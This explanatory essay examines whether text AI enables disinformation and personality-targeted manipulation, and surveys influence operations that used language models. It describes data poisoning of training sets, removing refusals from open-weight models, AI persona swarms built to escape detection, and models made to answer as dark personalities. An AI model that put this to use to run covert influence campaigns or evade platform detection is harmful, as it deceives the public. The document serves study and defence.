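# Generative text AI, disinformation and appeals to dark personality traits

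## What disinformation, text models and dark personality traits are

Generative text AI is software that writes prose in reply to a written request. The best-known example, OpenAI's ChatGPT, came out in November 2022 and had more than 100 million active users by January 2023, according to *Behind the Screen* (Weber, Rutinowski and Pauly, 2024). Such software can draft a cover letter or a false news report, and it can rewrite one report for twenty kinds of reader. Some of those readers will be vain, ruthless or ready to cheat, and a campaigner who knew which ones could promise them what such people tend to want. Evidence on how much harm this could do comes from research on propaganda, computer science and the psychology of personality, and each field has its own vocabulary.

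### Falsehood, manipulation and hidden senders

Disinformation consists of false or misleading claims that someone spreads knowing they are false or misleading. Misinformation is also false or misleading, but the person spreading it does not know that. If a manufacturer posts that a rival's kettles catch fire, knowing that they do not, the post is disinformation. A customer who believes the post and repeats it word for word to warn her sister is spreading misinformation.

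Vinay, Spitale and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction in *Emotional prompting amplifies disinformation generation in AI large language models*. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation that tracks extremism and online deception, uses a broader definition of misinformation in *Information Warfare and Online Manipulation*. It counts false content as misinformation whether or not anyone means to deceive, so all disinformation is also misinformation. Intent is also hard to observe, so researchers who study generated text often can't use it to identify disinformation. Vinay and colleagues counted a post written by a language model as disinformation if even one claim in it was false. That is a sensible rule for scoring text, but a model has no stake in whether anyone believes the post, and any intent to deceive belongs to the person who asked for it.

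Persuasion is the wider term and covers any communication that changes what people believe or do. Rational persuasion works by giving reasons, as when a doctor shows a patient the trial results and the patient decides to take the drug. Manipulation is harder to define. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in politics*, treats it as a form of power, distinct from both persuasion and force, that gets people to do what they were not at first inclined to do. For example, a salesman manipulates a customer when he makes her feel guilty for wasting his afternoon.

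Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of manipulation. Most of the accounts in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) define it as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. In one influential account, Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define it as hidden influence, which the target is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. This definition leaves out nagging and guilt trips, which are done openly but which most people would still call manipulative.

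The dispute matters here because appeals to vanity are borderline cases of manipulation. Philosophers of business have argued for decades about whether advertising that works by something other than information manipulates anyone. When an advert promises admiration to whoever buys a watch, the appeal is at least open. But if the advert was chosen using a profile of the reader's personality, without her knowledge, the hidden-influence view counts it as manipulative even when every word in it is true. Whether a message is true is a separate question from whether it manipulates. A surgeon who quotes a 90% survival rate is stating the same fact as one who quotes a 10% death rate, but some evidence suggests that patients agree to the operation more often when they hear the survival rate.

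An influence operation is an organised attempt to shape opinion or behaviour while hiding who is behind it. NATO StratCom COE, a centre in Riga that studies strategic communication, defines it more narrowly as efforts to influence democratic processes by methods that are illegitimate, though not always illegal, on behalf of interests that are often hidden. A property developer who uses fifty accounts in the names of invented residents to object to a cycle lane is conducting an influence operation in the broad sense. This is true even if his objections are sound, because he is hiding that they come from him.

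### How a text model writes

A large language model, or text model, produces text one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word. Given the opening "I cycled to", the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, perhaps 40% to "work", 15% to "the" and almost nothing to "purple". The software randomly draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. This repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end.

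The odds depend on billions of adjustable numbers inside the model, called parameters or weights. The developer's software sets these during training. It takes a passage from a huge collection of writing, has the model predict the next token, compares the prediction with the actual next token, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. After an enormous number of these steps, the model can continue most kinds of text in the right style, including advertisements, campaign speeches and swindlers' letters, since the collection contains all of them.

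Because the software picks tokens partly at random, the same request can produce a different text each time. To account for this, Weber and colleagues gave their models each questionnaire 100 times and averaged the results. Popa, Cola and colleagues (2026), in *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs*, set the "temperature", which controls how random the choice is, to zero. The variation is useful to propagandists, because a hundred accounts that post different wordings are harder to spot than a hundred that post the same text.

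After this first training, a model will continue a recipe or a libel with equal fluency, so developers train it further. People write example answers and rank the model's own attempts, and developers then adjust the model to make the kind of answer those people preferred more probable. One common method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. When a request is harmful, the preferred answer is a refusal. This safety training makes refusals more likely but does not install a list of forbidden texts. It also has to work from the request, and a request for a cheerful post about cycle lanes looks much the same whether it comes from a city council or from one person running fifty accounts.

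How people access a model affects how much control its developer has over its use. When people use a developer's service, the model stays on the company's computers, and the company can log and filter users' requests and close their accounts. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download. It runs on the user's own machines, where the developer can't monitor it, and a user with some skill can retrain it to weaken or remove its refusals. Of the seven models that Popa and colleagues tested, five were open-weight, from DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Mistral and Alibaba, and two were proprietary, from OpenAI and xAI.

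A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data, and companies build many different products on it. A dominant model is a foundation model, or a service built on one, that a large share of people and products rely on.

### Dark traits and how psychologists measure them

The phrase "dark triad" comes from *The Dark Triad of personality* (Paulhus and Williams, 2002), which describes three "offensive yet non-pathological" personalities. Narcissism involves grandiosity, entitlement and a sense of superiority. Machiavellianism is the manipulative personality. The first questionnaire for it asked people how far they agreed with statements from Machiavelli's books, and those who agreed tended to behave more coldly in the laboratory. Psychopathy, in its everyday form, combines impulsiveness and thrill-seeking with little empathy and little anxiety.

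The three traits overlap but appear to be distinct, though some psychologists suspected they were the same. Paulhus and Williams gave 245 students a questionnaire for each trait and found correlations between .25 and .50, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Even at .50, two traits share only a quarter of their variance (.50 squared). Of the five broad personality factors, only low agreeableness was associated with all three traits. Narcissists also overestimated their own intelligence, while Machiavellians did not.

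Buckels, Jones and Paulhus (2013) argued for adding everyday sadism to the dark triad as a fourth trait, making it the dark tetrad. In their experiments, both sadists and people with high dark triad scores would hurt an innocent person when it was easy, but only the sadists would do extra work for the chance.

A current questionnaire for all four traits, the Short Dark Tetrad, has 28 statements, seven for each trait, which respondents rate from 1 to 5. One sadism item asks, in effect, whether the respondent enjoys watching violent sport. *Screening for Dark Personalities*, by the psychologists who developed the questionnaire, reports that printing friendlier headings above the four groups of statements ("special", "crafty", "wild" and "mean") barely changed the answers.

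Honesty-humility comes from a different tradition. It is the H in the HEXACO model, which describes the whole of personality with six broad factors. In *The HEXACO Personality Inventory*, Lee and Ashton divide it into four narrower traits: sincerity, fairness, greed avoidance and modesty. They describe low scorers as people who flatter others to get favours, are willing to cheat for gain, want to enjoy and display wealth, and feel entitled to privileges that others do not have.

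In the longer version of the inventory, each narrow trait has four statements, some of which are reversed, so that agreement indicates less of the trait. The scorer recodes the answers to the reversed statements and then averages all four (Heckman, 2022). On a five-point scale, recoding means subtracting the answer from 6. For example, someone might answer 4 and 5 to two regular statements about fairness, and 2 and 1 to two reversed ones, one of which might say that he would take a bribe if nobody could find out. After recoding, his answers are 4, 5, 4 and 5, which average 4.5.

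Morten Moshagen, Benjamin Hilbig and Ingo Zettler proposed in 2018 that all dark traits come from a single disposition, the dark factor, or D. A person high in D pursues his own benefit while ignoring, accepting or even enjoying the harm to others, and holds beliefs that justify this to himself. In the University of Copenhagen's *Psychologists define 'the dark core of personality'*, Zettler compares D to general intelligence. People who do well on one kind of intelligence test tend to do well on others, and people high in one dark trait likewise tend to be high in others. *Measuring the Dark Core of Personality* (Moshagen, Zettler and Hilbig, 2019) presents sets of 70, 35 and 16 statements for measuring D directly, based on the answers of more than 165,000 people. Scores on these sets also correlated with actual behaviour, including cheating to get out of a boring task.

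D overlaps heavily with low honesty-humility. *Theoretical and empirical dissociations between the Dark Factor of Personality and low Honesty-Humility* reports four studies, with more than 2,500 people in total, in which the two shared about 66% of their variance, a correlation of roughly .8. They still differed in how well they accounted for particular dark traits over time. One difference is that the definition of D includes justifying beliefs, such as the view that the world is a competitive jungle or that stupid people deserve what they get.

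Whether the dark traits share one core or are distinct matters to anyone who wants to write to people who have them. If there is one core, one sort of message might work for all of them. If the traits are as distinct as Paulhus and Williams found, an appeal to admiration that suits a narcissist may not move a thrill-seeker, and the campaigner needs more detailed profiles, which are harder to get.

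These scores are matters of degree, with no cutoff at which a person becomes a narcissist. The developers of the Short Dark Tetrad warn that words like "sadist" in their paper are shorthand for a position on a scale, and that brief questionnaires cannot replace clinical measures of personality disorder. A high score means that a person agreed with a set of unflattering statements more than most people do, but it is not a diagnosis.

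### Dark operators, dark models and dark appeals

The phrase "AI and dark traits" can refer to three quite different things, and news reports and even research summaries slide between them.

The dark personality traits can be those of the person using the text model. *Screening for Dark Personalities* cites research in which sadism scores predict internet trolling, so people who enjoy hurting others may well be over-represented among those who misuse text models. That would help explain why they do it, but not what they write or whether it works.

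Researchers also give personality questionnaires to text models. Weber and colleagues gave the 70-statement test for D to two OpenAI models from 2023. On the five-point scale, GPT-3.5 averaged 1.62 and GPT-4 averaged 1.87, both low by human standards. When the researchers told the models to answer as an antagonistic person, GPT-3.5's average rose to 2.82 and GPT-4's to 4.38.

Popa and colleagues found the same malleability in newer models, using a test with about 1,000 everyday situations for each trait. When told to come across as ruthless candidates for a senior job, most of the models chose the Machiavellian and narcissistic answers over 70 percentage points more often. Questionnaires designed for humans also work poorly on models. Popa and colleagues describe earlier research in which models agreed both that they were extroverts and that they were introverts. The scores are best read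 as a record of what a model writes under a given instruction. A model that scores low on dark traits can still write an advert that flatters vain readers.

A dark-trait appeal, the main subject here, is a message that offers its reader what people high in dark traits tend to want, such as status, power or revenge. A low-honesty appeal is a dark-trait appeal that offers gain by cheating, bending rules or exploiting others. Both terms refer to the reader's traits, so a kind person could use a well-behaved model to send such a message, for example to advertise bicycles.

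### The five links of a targeted campaign

A city council that wants more people to cycle to work might fit its messages to their personalities, a practice known as trait matching. This takes five steps, and anyone using trait matching for harmful purposes has to complete the same ones.

| Link | What the council does | What a text model changes |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a claim | Settles on "cycling saves time and money" | Little: it can suggest claims, but someone must decide which one serves the purpose |
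| Profile people | Sends out a questionnaire, or guesses traits from what people post | Something: it can guess at traits from a person's writing, if the council has any |
| Write messages | Drafts a version for each type of person | A great deal: the cost of another version falls almost to nothing |
| Deliver them | Buys adverts, sends emails, puts up posters | Little: software can automate the sending, but money, accounts and an audience come from elsewhere |
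| Measure the response | Counts bicycles in the racks | Something: it can sort written replies, but the council still has to count the bicycles |

The model's direct effect is greatest in the middle row. But a campaign needs every link, and cheap writing does not make up for bad profiling. Suppose the council wants to reach the 1,000 most status-hungry people among 10,000 commuters, and its method correctly picks out half of them but also wrongly picks out a fifth of everybody else (the figures are invented). It will flag 500 of the right people and 1,800 of the wrong ones, so fewer than one in four of those who get the special message are the people it was written for. The same kind of calculation applies to all microtargeting, the practice of sending different messages to small groups or individuals based on data about them, including the work of Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy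 that made personality targeting famous.

A neutral message might read: "Cycling to work is cheap, keeps you fit and takes about twenty minutes from most of the city." One that appeals to status might read: "A good bicycle gets noticed. Arrive looking like the person others want to be." One for readers who like getting ahead of others might read: "Your colleagues are still sitting in traffic. You are already at your desk. Let them queue." None of these is false or very sinister. They all recommend cycling to work, but each offers a different reward. A low-honesty version would go further and hint that nobody checks who claims the cycling allowance.

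To find out whether the matching works, the council has to send both versions, at random, to people with high and low scores. Sending only the status version to status-hungry people would not be enough. Suppose 10% of each group take up cycling after the neutral message, compared with 16% of high scorers and 12% of low scorers after the status message. The status message adds six percentage points among high scorers and two among low scorers, so the benefit that depends on personality is the difference, four points. If it had raised both groups to 14%, it would be the better message for both, and the council could send it to everyone without using the questionnaire.

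## Three views of how serious the danger is

Text models make the writing in a disinformation campaign far cheaper but leave most of the other steps roughly as they were. Researchers who agree on this still disagree about how serious the danger is. Some think manipulation will now grow because writing was the expensive part. Others think campaigns fail because they lack an audience, which cheaper writing does not provide. A third group worries more about the models themselves than about campaigns, because so many people now go to the models for answers.

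DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, grants that generative AI can raise the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but notes that it is still unclear whether those campaigns influence public opinion. The three terms in her title help separate the three views. The cheap-text view starts from production, the making of messages. The limited-reach view denies that more production brings more persuasion. The dependence view is about power, which for text models includes control over the systems that people rely on for information.

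### The cheap-text view: manipulation was short of writers

The Russian effort to interfere in the 2016 US presidential election took hundreds of people. The best known worked for the Internet Research Agency (IRA), where staff posed online as Black Americans or as conservative activists. On the cheap-text view, the need for payrolls like that one kept manipulation in check, and text models remove it. The argument goes like this:

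1. Covert manipulation needs a great deal of competent writing, and the cost of it has kept campaigns few, small and repetitive.
2. A text model can now do most of this writing well enough.
3. It can also reword each message, and fit it to its reader, for almost nothing.
4. Messages that vary are harder to detect than copies, and messages that fit their readers persuade better.
5. Manipulation will therefore become cheaper, more varied and more personal, and it will do more harm.

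*Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) makes the fullest case that labour was the constraint on influence campaigns. It argues that existing campaigns suffer from a lack of resources, poor content and early detection, and that a shortage of good writers makes all three worse. Russian military intelligence once ran a fake news site, the Inside Syria Media Center, with invented journalists. These journalists began to plagiarise one another, and when an editor asked about an article he had received from one of them, the odd reply led him to investigate the site. Propagandists linked to the IRA later hired real freelancers, some of whom looked into the outlets they were writing for and exposed them. A text model produces a new article in seconds, without involving a freelancer who might become suspicious.

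*Truth, Lies, and Automation* (Buchanan and colleagues, 2021), a report from CSET, a Georgetown University centre that studies technology and security, tested whether a model could write well enough for disinformation campaigns. OpenAI gave the researchers free access to GPT-3, then its leading model, and they tried it on six tasks common in such campaigns. It needed little human help to produce many short messages on one theme. It did reasonably well at rewriting news articles with a new slant, though that trial was small. For messages aimed at particular groups, or meant to change people's views, they paired GPT-3 with a person who wrote the requests and picked the best results. After survey respondents read five short messages that GPT-3 had written and people had selected, the share who opposed sanctions on China doubled. This is some evidence that the writing could persuade people who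 read it, but the researchers showed respondents the messages directly, so the survey did not test whether a campaign could find readers.

Buchanan and colleagues did not think that GPT-3 could run a campaign alone. According to their report, as quoted in Axios' *The disinformation threat from text-generating AI* (2021), no autonomous system of the time could have replaced the whole IRA, and the model's real strength was scale. They also called their results a low-end estimate, and on capability they were right, since GPT-3 is far less capable than the models of 2026. In The New York Times' *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns*, Frenkel, Tan and Volz (2026) report on campaigns, still crude, in which AI agents (programs that can operate other software unaided) opened the fake accounts as well as writing the posts.

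To calculate what a model saves on writing, suppose an hour of labour costs w, and in that hour a person can write H posts or check R posts drafted by a model. Writing n posts by hand costs n × w/H. If only a fraction p of the model's drafts are usable, it has to produce n/p drafts. Each costs c to generate and w/R to check, so the total is (n/p) × (c + w/R). For an existing model, c is close to zero, so the model is cheaper whenever R/H > 1/p, the condition that Goldstein and colleagues give. If one draft in five is usable, the model saves money as long as a person can check more than five posts in the time it takes to write one.

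In an invented example, a worker paid $20 an hour can write ten posts or check 120 of the model's drafts in that hour, and one draft in four is usable. A post then costs $2 by hand and about 67 cents with the model. A campaign that only wants volume can skip the checking, which cuts the cost to almost nothing. But the formula covers only writing, so if writing is a tenth of a campaign's spending, making it free saves a tenth.

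Goldstein and colleagues expect the saving to change who runs influence operations and how. Lower costs let smaller players take part, even individuals. A Harvard Medical School student, for example, submitted comments written by GPT-2, a model from 2019, to an Idaho consultation on public health insurance, and volunteers could not tell them from comments by real people. Firms that sell influence operations could get access to the models through their ordinary marketing work. Operators could hold one-to-one conversations with their targets and stop pasting the same text into hundreds of accounts, a habit that has often exposed them. Goldstein and colleagues present all this as possible rather than inevitable, much as Buchanan and colleagues did two years earlier.

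Personalised messages raise a separate concern. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* suggests that text models may soon remove the need for people to do two tasks that have limited microtargeting, profiling each person and writing for each one. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) describe a "manipulation machine" that would do both without human involvement. One program infers people's personalities from what they do online, a text model rewrites an advert to suit each personality, and another program scores the new versions to check that they fit. The effects they found were small, but they argue that small effects add up across a large population, since a fraction of a percentage point often decides an election. Rewording an advert to suit a personality did not break OpenAI's rules, so refusals would not stop the machine.

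Simchon and colleagues worked with openness to experience, which is not a dark trait. Extending their system to vain or dishonest readers requires the added assumption that such people respond to different appeals from everyone else.

The premise that tailored messages persuade better is the most strongly disputed. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, found that GPT-4's political messages persuaded people but that tailoring them brought no significant gain. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. If they are right, AI would still make manipulation cheap and varied, but profiling would be wasted effort, and a campaigner would do better to send everyone the best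 general message.

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) take the argument further in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*. They expect "swarms" of AI-run personas with lasting identities and memories, which pursue a shared goal in varied tones, adjust to how people respond, and work across platforms with hardly any supervision. If the property developer who opposed the cycle lane ran his fifty invented residents as a swarm, one might be a retired bus driver who complains about parking in March, announces a grandchild in April and first mentions the cycle lane in May. Software that looks for accounts behaving alike would probably miss him.

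Much of the harm they fear comes from a false appearance of agreement. People treat their neighbours' opinions as evidence, which is reasonable if the neighbours formed them separately. A council can learn a lot about what residents think from fifty separate objections, but it can't distinguish these from fifty objections sent by one developer, which show only what that developer thinks.

Schroeder and colleagues call these harms conditional. They think the harms are more likely where platforms reward engagement and do little to establish where posts come from, and they acknowledge that growing public scepticism may help. So far there is more evidence that swarms are feasible than that they work. In *IO Factory*, Schroeder (2026) ran influence campaigns with up to 100,000 agents, but the platform was simulated, and the beliefs that shifted were variables in the program.

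They also note that one percent of Twitter users saw 70% of what the IRA posted there in its 2016 operation, and that researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues attribute this partly to the cost and slowness of human operators, and point out that the IRA also wanted to spread distrust, a different aim from changing votes. But the Russian effort had hundreds of people and still reached few readers, so its problem may not have been a shortage of writers.

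### The limited-reach view: manipulation is short of readers

That suspicion is the heart of the limited-reach view, which runs:

1. A false message can affect only the people who see it, and attention is finite.
2. The internet already holds far more falsehood than most people ever look at.
3. The minority who read a lot of it seek it out, because it suits what they already believe.
4. Cheaper text does not make people pay more attention, trust strangers more or want more falsehood.
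5. Cheaper text will therefore change little.

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) make this case in *Misinformation reloaded?*, in response to fears that misinformation would become more plentiful, more convincing and more personal. On quantity, they point out that the average internet user reads very little misinformation, even though it is mostly free and good journalism is often behind a paywall. A small and very active group reads most of it. Its members have the same access as everyone else, but they tend to be strong partisans or to have little trust in institutions. The argument carries over to dark-trait appeals, because people who enjoy hearing that rules are for fools can already find plenty of material that says so.

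On quality, they use a calculation from earlier work by two of them. People read so much more reliable news than misinformation that, for misinformation to outweigh it, text models would have to raise the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable news. Suppose a person reads 98 reliable items for every two misleading ones. If misleading items become twice as appealing and reliable ones don't change, she reads about four misleading items for every 98 reliable ones. That is still not many, but the threshold seems too high. Misinformation can do harm without outweighing reliable news, and in this example she reads twice as much of it. The increase would also probably fall mostly on the people who already read the most misinformation.

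On personalised messages, they reply that text models do not improve the systems that deliver adverts to chosen people, and that targeted political adverts have small effects anyway. They add that the models of 2023 held no direct information about individual users. This last point weakens as people tell chatbots more about themselves.

In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) compared this view with what happened in the 2024 elections. They examined 78 uses of AI that WIRED had recorded around the world and found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. For each of the other 39, they estimated that hiring an editor, voice actor or Photoshop expert to make a similar fake would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars. They also cite a count of misinformation about the US election in which fakes made without AI appeared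 seven times as often as AI-generated ones. They argue that misinformation succeeds with people who already agree with its message, so it does not need to be sophisticated.

The price comparison is convincing for a single video or robocall. It is less convincing for text, because the cheap-text view predicts thousands of different messages, so the cost of each one matters. The database also contains only what somebody noticed, and a cloned voice of the president is easier to notice than a paragraph of ordinary prose. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the database may have many gaps.

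In 2024 OpenAI banned accounts linked to five covert operations that had used its models, and it reported that none had reached a large audience. Ben Nimmo, an investigator at the company, says in Michigan Public's *OpenAI removes influence operations tied to Russia, China and Israel* that such operations still face "the old problem of how to get people to fall for it". They can produce the content, but they struggle without a credible way to put it in front of people. Two years later, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* similarly places an operation that spread false claims about ChatGPT itself in Category One, the lowest of the Breakout Scale's six categories. Nimmo warns, however, that operations that fail for years can suddenly break out if nobody is looking for them.

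Text that is easy to generate may help an operation reach people, because getting an audience takes some writing. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October 2026, describes two operations that used invented journalists and a think tank to spread their messages. An article that an invented journalist places with a real outlet reaches the outlet's readers and gains some of its credibility. Models may also help operators choose an audience. *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation*, a Bloomberg report (Drozdiak, 2026), quotes Senator Mark Warner as saying that AI tools can help foreign operators plan campaigns and identify whom to target. The premise that easily generated text does nothing for attention or trust is therefore too strong, although operators must still do much more than plan to reach an audience.

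The limited-reach view also tends to assume that a campaign fails unless it changes what people believe. Jackson and Hendrix (2026), in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, describe Clemson University research on a Russian campaign that spread fabricated stories about the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy. They report that Russia's operations now aim to change what people talk about and rarely try to change beliefs. Goldstein and colleagues had made a similar point about distraction. For example, a city council could draw attention away from its late buses by starting an argument about a cycle lane, without convincing anyone that the buses run on time. Producing a large volume of text may help a campaign distract people even if nobody believes it.

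Some researchers accept that people have used AI less deceptively than many feared, but explain it differently. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) finds that influencers, political consultants and other creators mostly use AI openly, or to promote someone rather than to attack, because they want to avoid legal trouble and damage to their reputations. It treats these risks, and whether content suits its social setting, as more important than quality, price or distribution. This explanation leads to different predictions, because fear for one's reputation restrains a consultant with clients to lose much more than an anonymous operator abroad.

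Simon, Altay and Mercier acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from wealthy democracies with competitive media, and that they cannot rule out worse effects elsewhere. In *Generative AI and elections*, Simon and Altay nonetheless apply the same reasoning to elections and again call the current concerns overblown.

### The dependence view: the model has the readers already

Both views so far picture a propagandist who writes messages and then has to find people to read them. A widely used chatbot has no such difficulty, because people come to it with questions. The dependence view builds on this:

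1. A large and growing share of people, and of the products they use, rely on a few models for information and advice.
2. People give a chatbot's answer more credit than they would give a stranger's post.
3. Those answers can be false, or can lean consistently one way.
4. Where many products share a model, one fault reaches all their users, and each user sees the answer alone, with nobody there to dispute it.
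5. The greater danger therefore lies in dependence on a few models, and it would exist even if there were no outside propagandists.

This argument draws on writers with rather different worries. Freear (2025), in *It's the Algorithm, Stupid*, published by the British defence and security think tank RUSI, describes the reliance on AI models. AI companies let others connect their software to a model, so a model can end up inside search engines, social media services and many other programs. Freear also observes that people often reveal their attitudes unintentionally when they talk to chatbots. A campaigner has to guess at personality from scraps of public writing, whereas the company that runs a dominant model may have months of private conversation.

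In the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, Brandt (2026) argues that chatbots can give an influence operation credibility that no social media post could match. Her example is a fake video about a Texas Senate candidate. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated its false claims.

Often a model gives a false or slanted answer simply because it gets something wrong. A developer could also slant a model on purpose. Goldstein and colleagues imagine one whose training data always mentions a certain group alongside false bad news about it. An innocent-looking product based on that model, such as a customer support chatbot, might then produce slanted text without its users being able to tell. Or outsiders can plant material in the training data. Schroeder and colleagues point to the "Pravda" network, a pro-Kremlin operation that duplicates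 articles across hundreds of websites. Few people visit the sites, but the propagandists don't need human readers, because the sites' main audience appears to be the software that collects text for training models.

A bias in an assistant's answers can be very hard for a user to see. If an assistant answers ten million questions a year about commuting, and recommends one make of bicycle in 30% of its answers when an even-handed adviser would do so in 20%, it makes a million extra recommendations. Each user gets one sensible-sounding suggestion for a good bicycle and has no reason to complain. Only someone who collected thousands of answers would find the pattern, whereas an investigator can at least look at a fake account's posts.

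In 2023, Simon, Altay and Mercier mostly discounted the danger of chatbots' mistakes. They accepted that such tools would mislead some people, but saw no clear way for the mistakes of well-meaning users to spread and endanger society, and they noted that newer models avoided many of the errors of older ones. Kapoor and Narayanan are less reassuring. They count wrong answers about elections as non-deceptive, but say that people rely too heavily on flawed models because nobody makes the flaws clear to them.

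A dominant model can give the same wrong answer to a million people separately, so a mistake does not have to travel from one user to another, as the objection about spreading assumes. The objection is still partly right about ordinary errors. If 2% of ten million answers are wrong, the assistant has misled people 200,000 times, but mistakes that point in all directions will not move public opinion in any particular one. The argument that the danger is serious is much stronger for a consistent lean than for random error, and a consistent lean usually needs a cause, such as a developer's decision, a skewed body of training text or planted material.

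The premise about credit is the weakest. Freear himself reports that AI-written messages can seem virtuous and trustworthy as long as readers do not know a machine wrote them, and that people often will not believe technology unless it has a human face. Chatbot users know that a machine wrote what they are reading. They may trust it anyway, as people trust a calculator or a satnav, but that claim needs evidence.

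The limited-reach view of fake accounts fits rather well with the dependence view of chatbots. If Nimmo is right that distribution is the hard part, there is more reason to worry about chatbots, which already have distribution.

### Where the views part

All three views are consistent with text models making messages cheaper and more plentiful. They differ on what happens after that, and the differences depend on five factual questions.

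| Question | Cheap-text view | Limited-reach view | Dependence view |
|---|---|---|---|
| What have real operations achieved with text models? | More operations by more kinds of people, and growing audiences as the models improve | More text, but audiences about as small as before | Small audiences, except where a chatbot picks up the claim |
| Does AI-written text persuade, even when it is false? | Yes, at least about as well as text by human propagandists | Somewhat in experiments, where people have to read it, but rarely outside them | Yes, above all when it comes from an assistant that people already use |
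| Does matching a message to personality help? | Yes, by a little for each person and a lot in total | Hardly, and not enough to repay the trouble | Possibly, and the company that runs the model is best placed to do it |
| Do people high in dark traits respond to dark-trait appeals? | Yes, and models make it cheap to write to them | Perhaps, but they can already find as much of this as they want | No firm prediction |
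| What does a dominant model add? | Convenience for the campaigner, who could use an open-weight model instead | Little, because its mistakes do not travel far | A great deal, because it reaches people directly |

Some answers would settle less than they seem to. An experiment in which AI-written text changes people's minds supports the cheap-text view, but someone who holds the limited-reach view can accept the result and still question whether anyone would read the text without being paid. A finding that trait matching fails would refute the idea of a manipulation machine but not the case for swarms, which could do harm with unmatched messages. An operation that won a large audience because it used a text model would be much harder to reconcile with the limited-reach view, particularly if similar operations without one had failed.

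Small audiences are harder to interpret as evidence. The limited-reach view predicts them, but a defender of the cheap-text view can always reply that the models were not yet good enough. That reply becomes less persuasive each time someone uses it. Kapoor and Narayanan list warnings from 2019, 2023 and 2024 of a coming wave of AI disinformation, and say that no such wave arrived. The limited-reach view also has a weakness, because researchers can measure the audiences only of operations that have been found. Goldstein and colleagues note that public records of takedowns probably undercount influence operations, since the people behind them try to keep them secret. The evidence would therefore miss any operation that used text models well enough to escape detection, which is the kind the cheap-text view predicts.

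## What influence operations have done with language models, and whom they reached

The companies that run text models have published dozens of cases in which they caught people using the models for covert propaganda. Most of these operations reached hardly anyone. The few that found a real audience reached it mainly through radio stations and news outlets, which is roughly what the limited-reach view predicts. The operations still used the models heavily, though much of that use was for office work that the public never saw.

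### How far a message spreads

Outsiders find it very hard to tell whether an influence operation has changed anyone's mind. *The Breakout Scale* (Nimmo, 2020) gives the example of two rival rallies that the Internet Research Agency secretly organised in Houston in May 2016, one against an Islamic cultural centre and one in its defence. Fewer than a dozen people came to the first and about 60 to the second, and nobody was hurt. Whether the rallies succeeded depends on what the organisers wanted, which outsiders don't know. Audience figures can mislead too. News outlets reported that as many as 126 million Americans could have seen the agency's posts on Facebook, but that figure left out every other platform and didn't show how often each person saw a post.

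Nimmo, who now investigates influence operations for OpenAI, proposed tracking whether a message spreads beyond the community where the operator planted it, which outsiders can observe. His scale has six categories, and his examples all date from before operators had good text models.

| Category | What happens to the message | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One | It stays in one community on one platform | A Polish campaign in 2017 produced 15,000 tweets in a few minutes and was dead within a couple of hours |
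| Two | It spreads between communities on one platform, or appears on several platforms without spreading on any | A pro-Chinese network posted on YouTube, Facebook and Twitter, but only its own accounts reacted |
| Three | It spreads between communities on several platforms, but the mainstream media don't report it | The "Pizzagate" conspiracy theory, before the press covered it |
| Four | Mainstream media repeat it | Reuters briefly reported a false Iranian story about Qatar's World Cup |
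| Five | A celebrity, politician or other prominent figure repeats it | WikiLeaks offered to host emails that Russian military intelligence had stolen from the US Democratic Party |
| Six | It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or it calls for violence | The party's chair resigned after the same leak |

The property developer with fifty invented residents would be in Category One if only his own accounts discussed the cycle lane on a neighbourhood forum. He would reach Category Four if the local paper quoted one of the invented residents, and Category Six if the council then scrapped the lane. He could reach Category Six with a few hundred readers. The scale is based on where a message spread, not how many people saw it, so a post that a million people saw on one platform could rank lower.

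*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* points out that the scale also works better for operations that need to go viral than for those that don't depend on wide exposure. For example, an operator who writes to thirty carefully chosen officials could fully achieve his aims and still score a two.

### Three operations that used Claude

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence operations that used the company's text model, Claude, and that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic rated eight of them: one in Category One, three in Category Two, three in Category Three and one in Category Four. Some of these ratings look too high. One man in Bangladesh produced fake news videos that appeared on several platforms, and Anthropic put his operation in Category Three. But it found no evidence that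 the videos reached anyone beyond the accounts that posted them, which would put the operation in Category Two by Nimmo's definition.

In mid-2025, LKM Company, a French digital advertising agency, registered about 70 news websites within ten weeks, paired them with accounts on X, and added more than 250 other accounts to comment on the articles. The sites posed as independent local newsrooms with invented journalists. The agency used Claude to write some articles from scratch and to rewrite others from real journalism, and the network published at least 8,913 of them in about 20 languages. It sometimes slanted the same story in opposite political directions for different readers, or added politics to a story that had none. Anthropic concluded that the agency supported whichever side paid it.

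Hardly anyone seems to have read the articles, and Anthropic placed the network in Category Two. Anthropic says it intervened early, before the network could build an audience. But the sites went up in mid-2025 and the bans in the report date from December or later, so the sites had several months to find readers. Only 318 of the articles, under 4%, were about the Democratic Republic of Congo, the one subject on which investigators found signs of a paying customer. Much of the rest may have been filler to make the sites look like newspapers.

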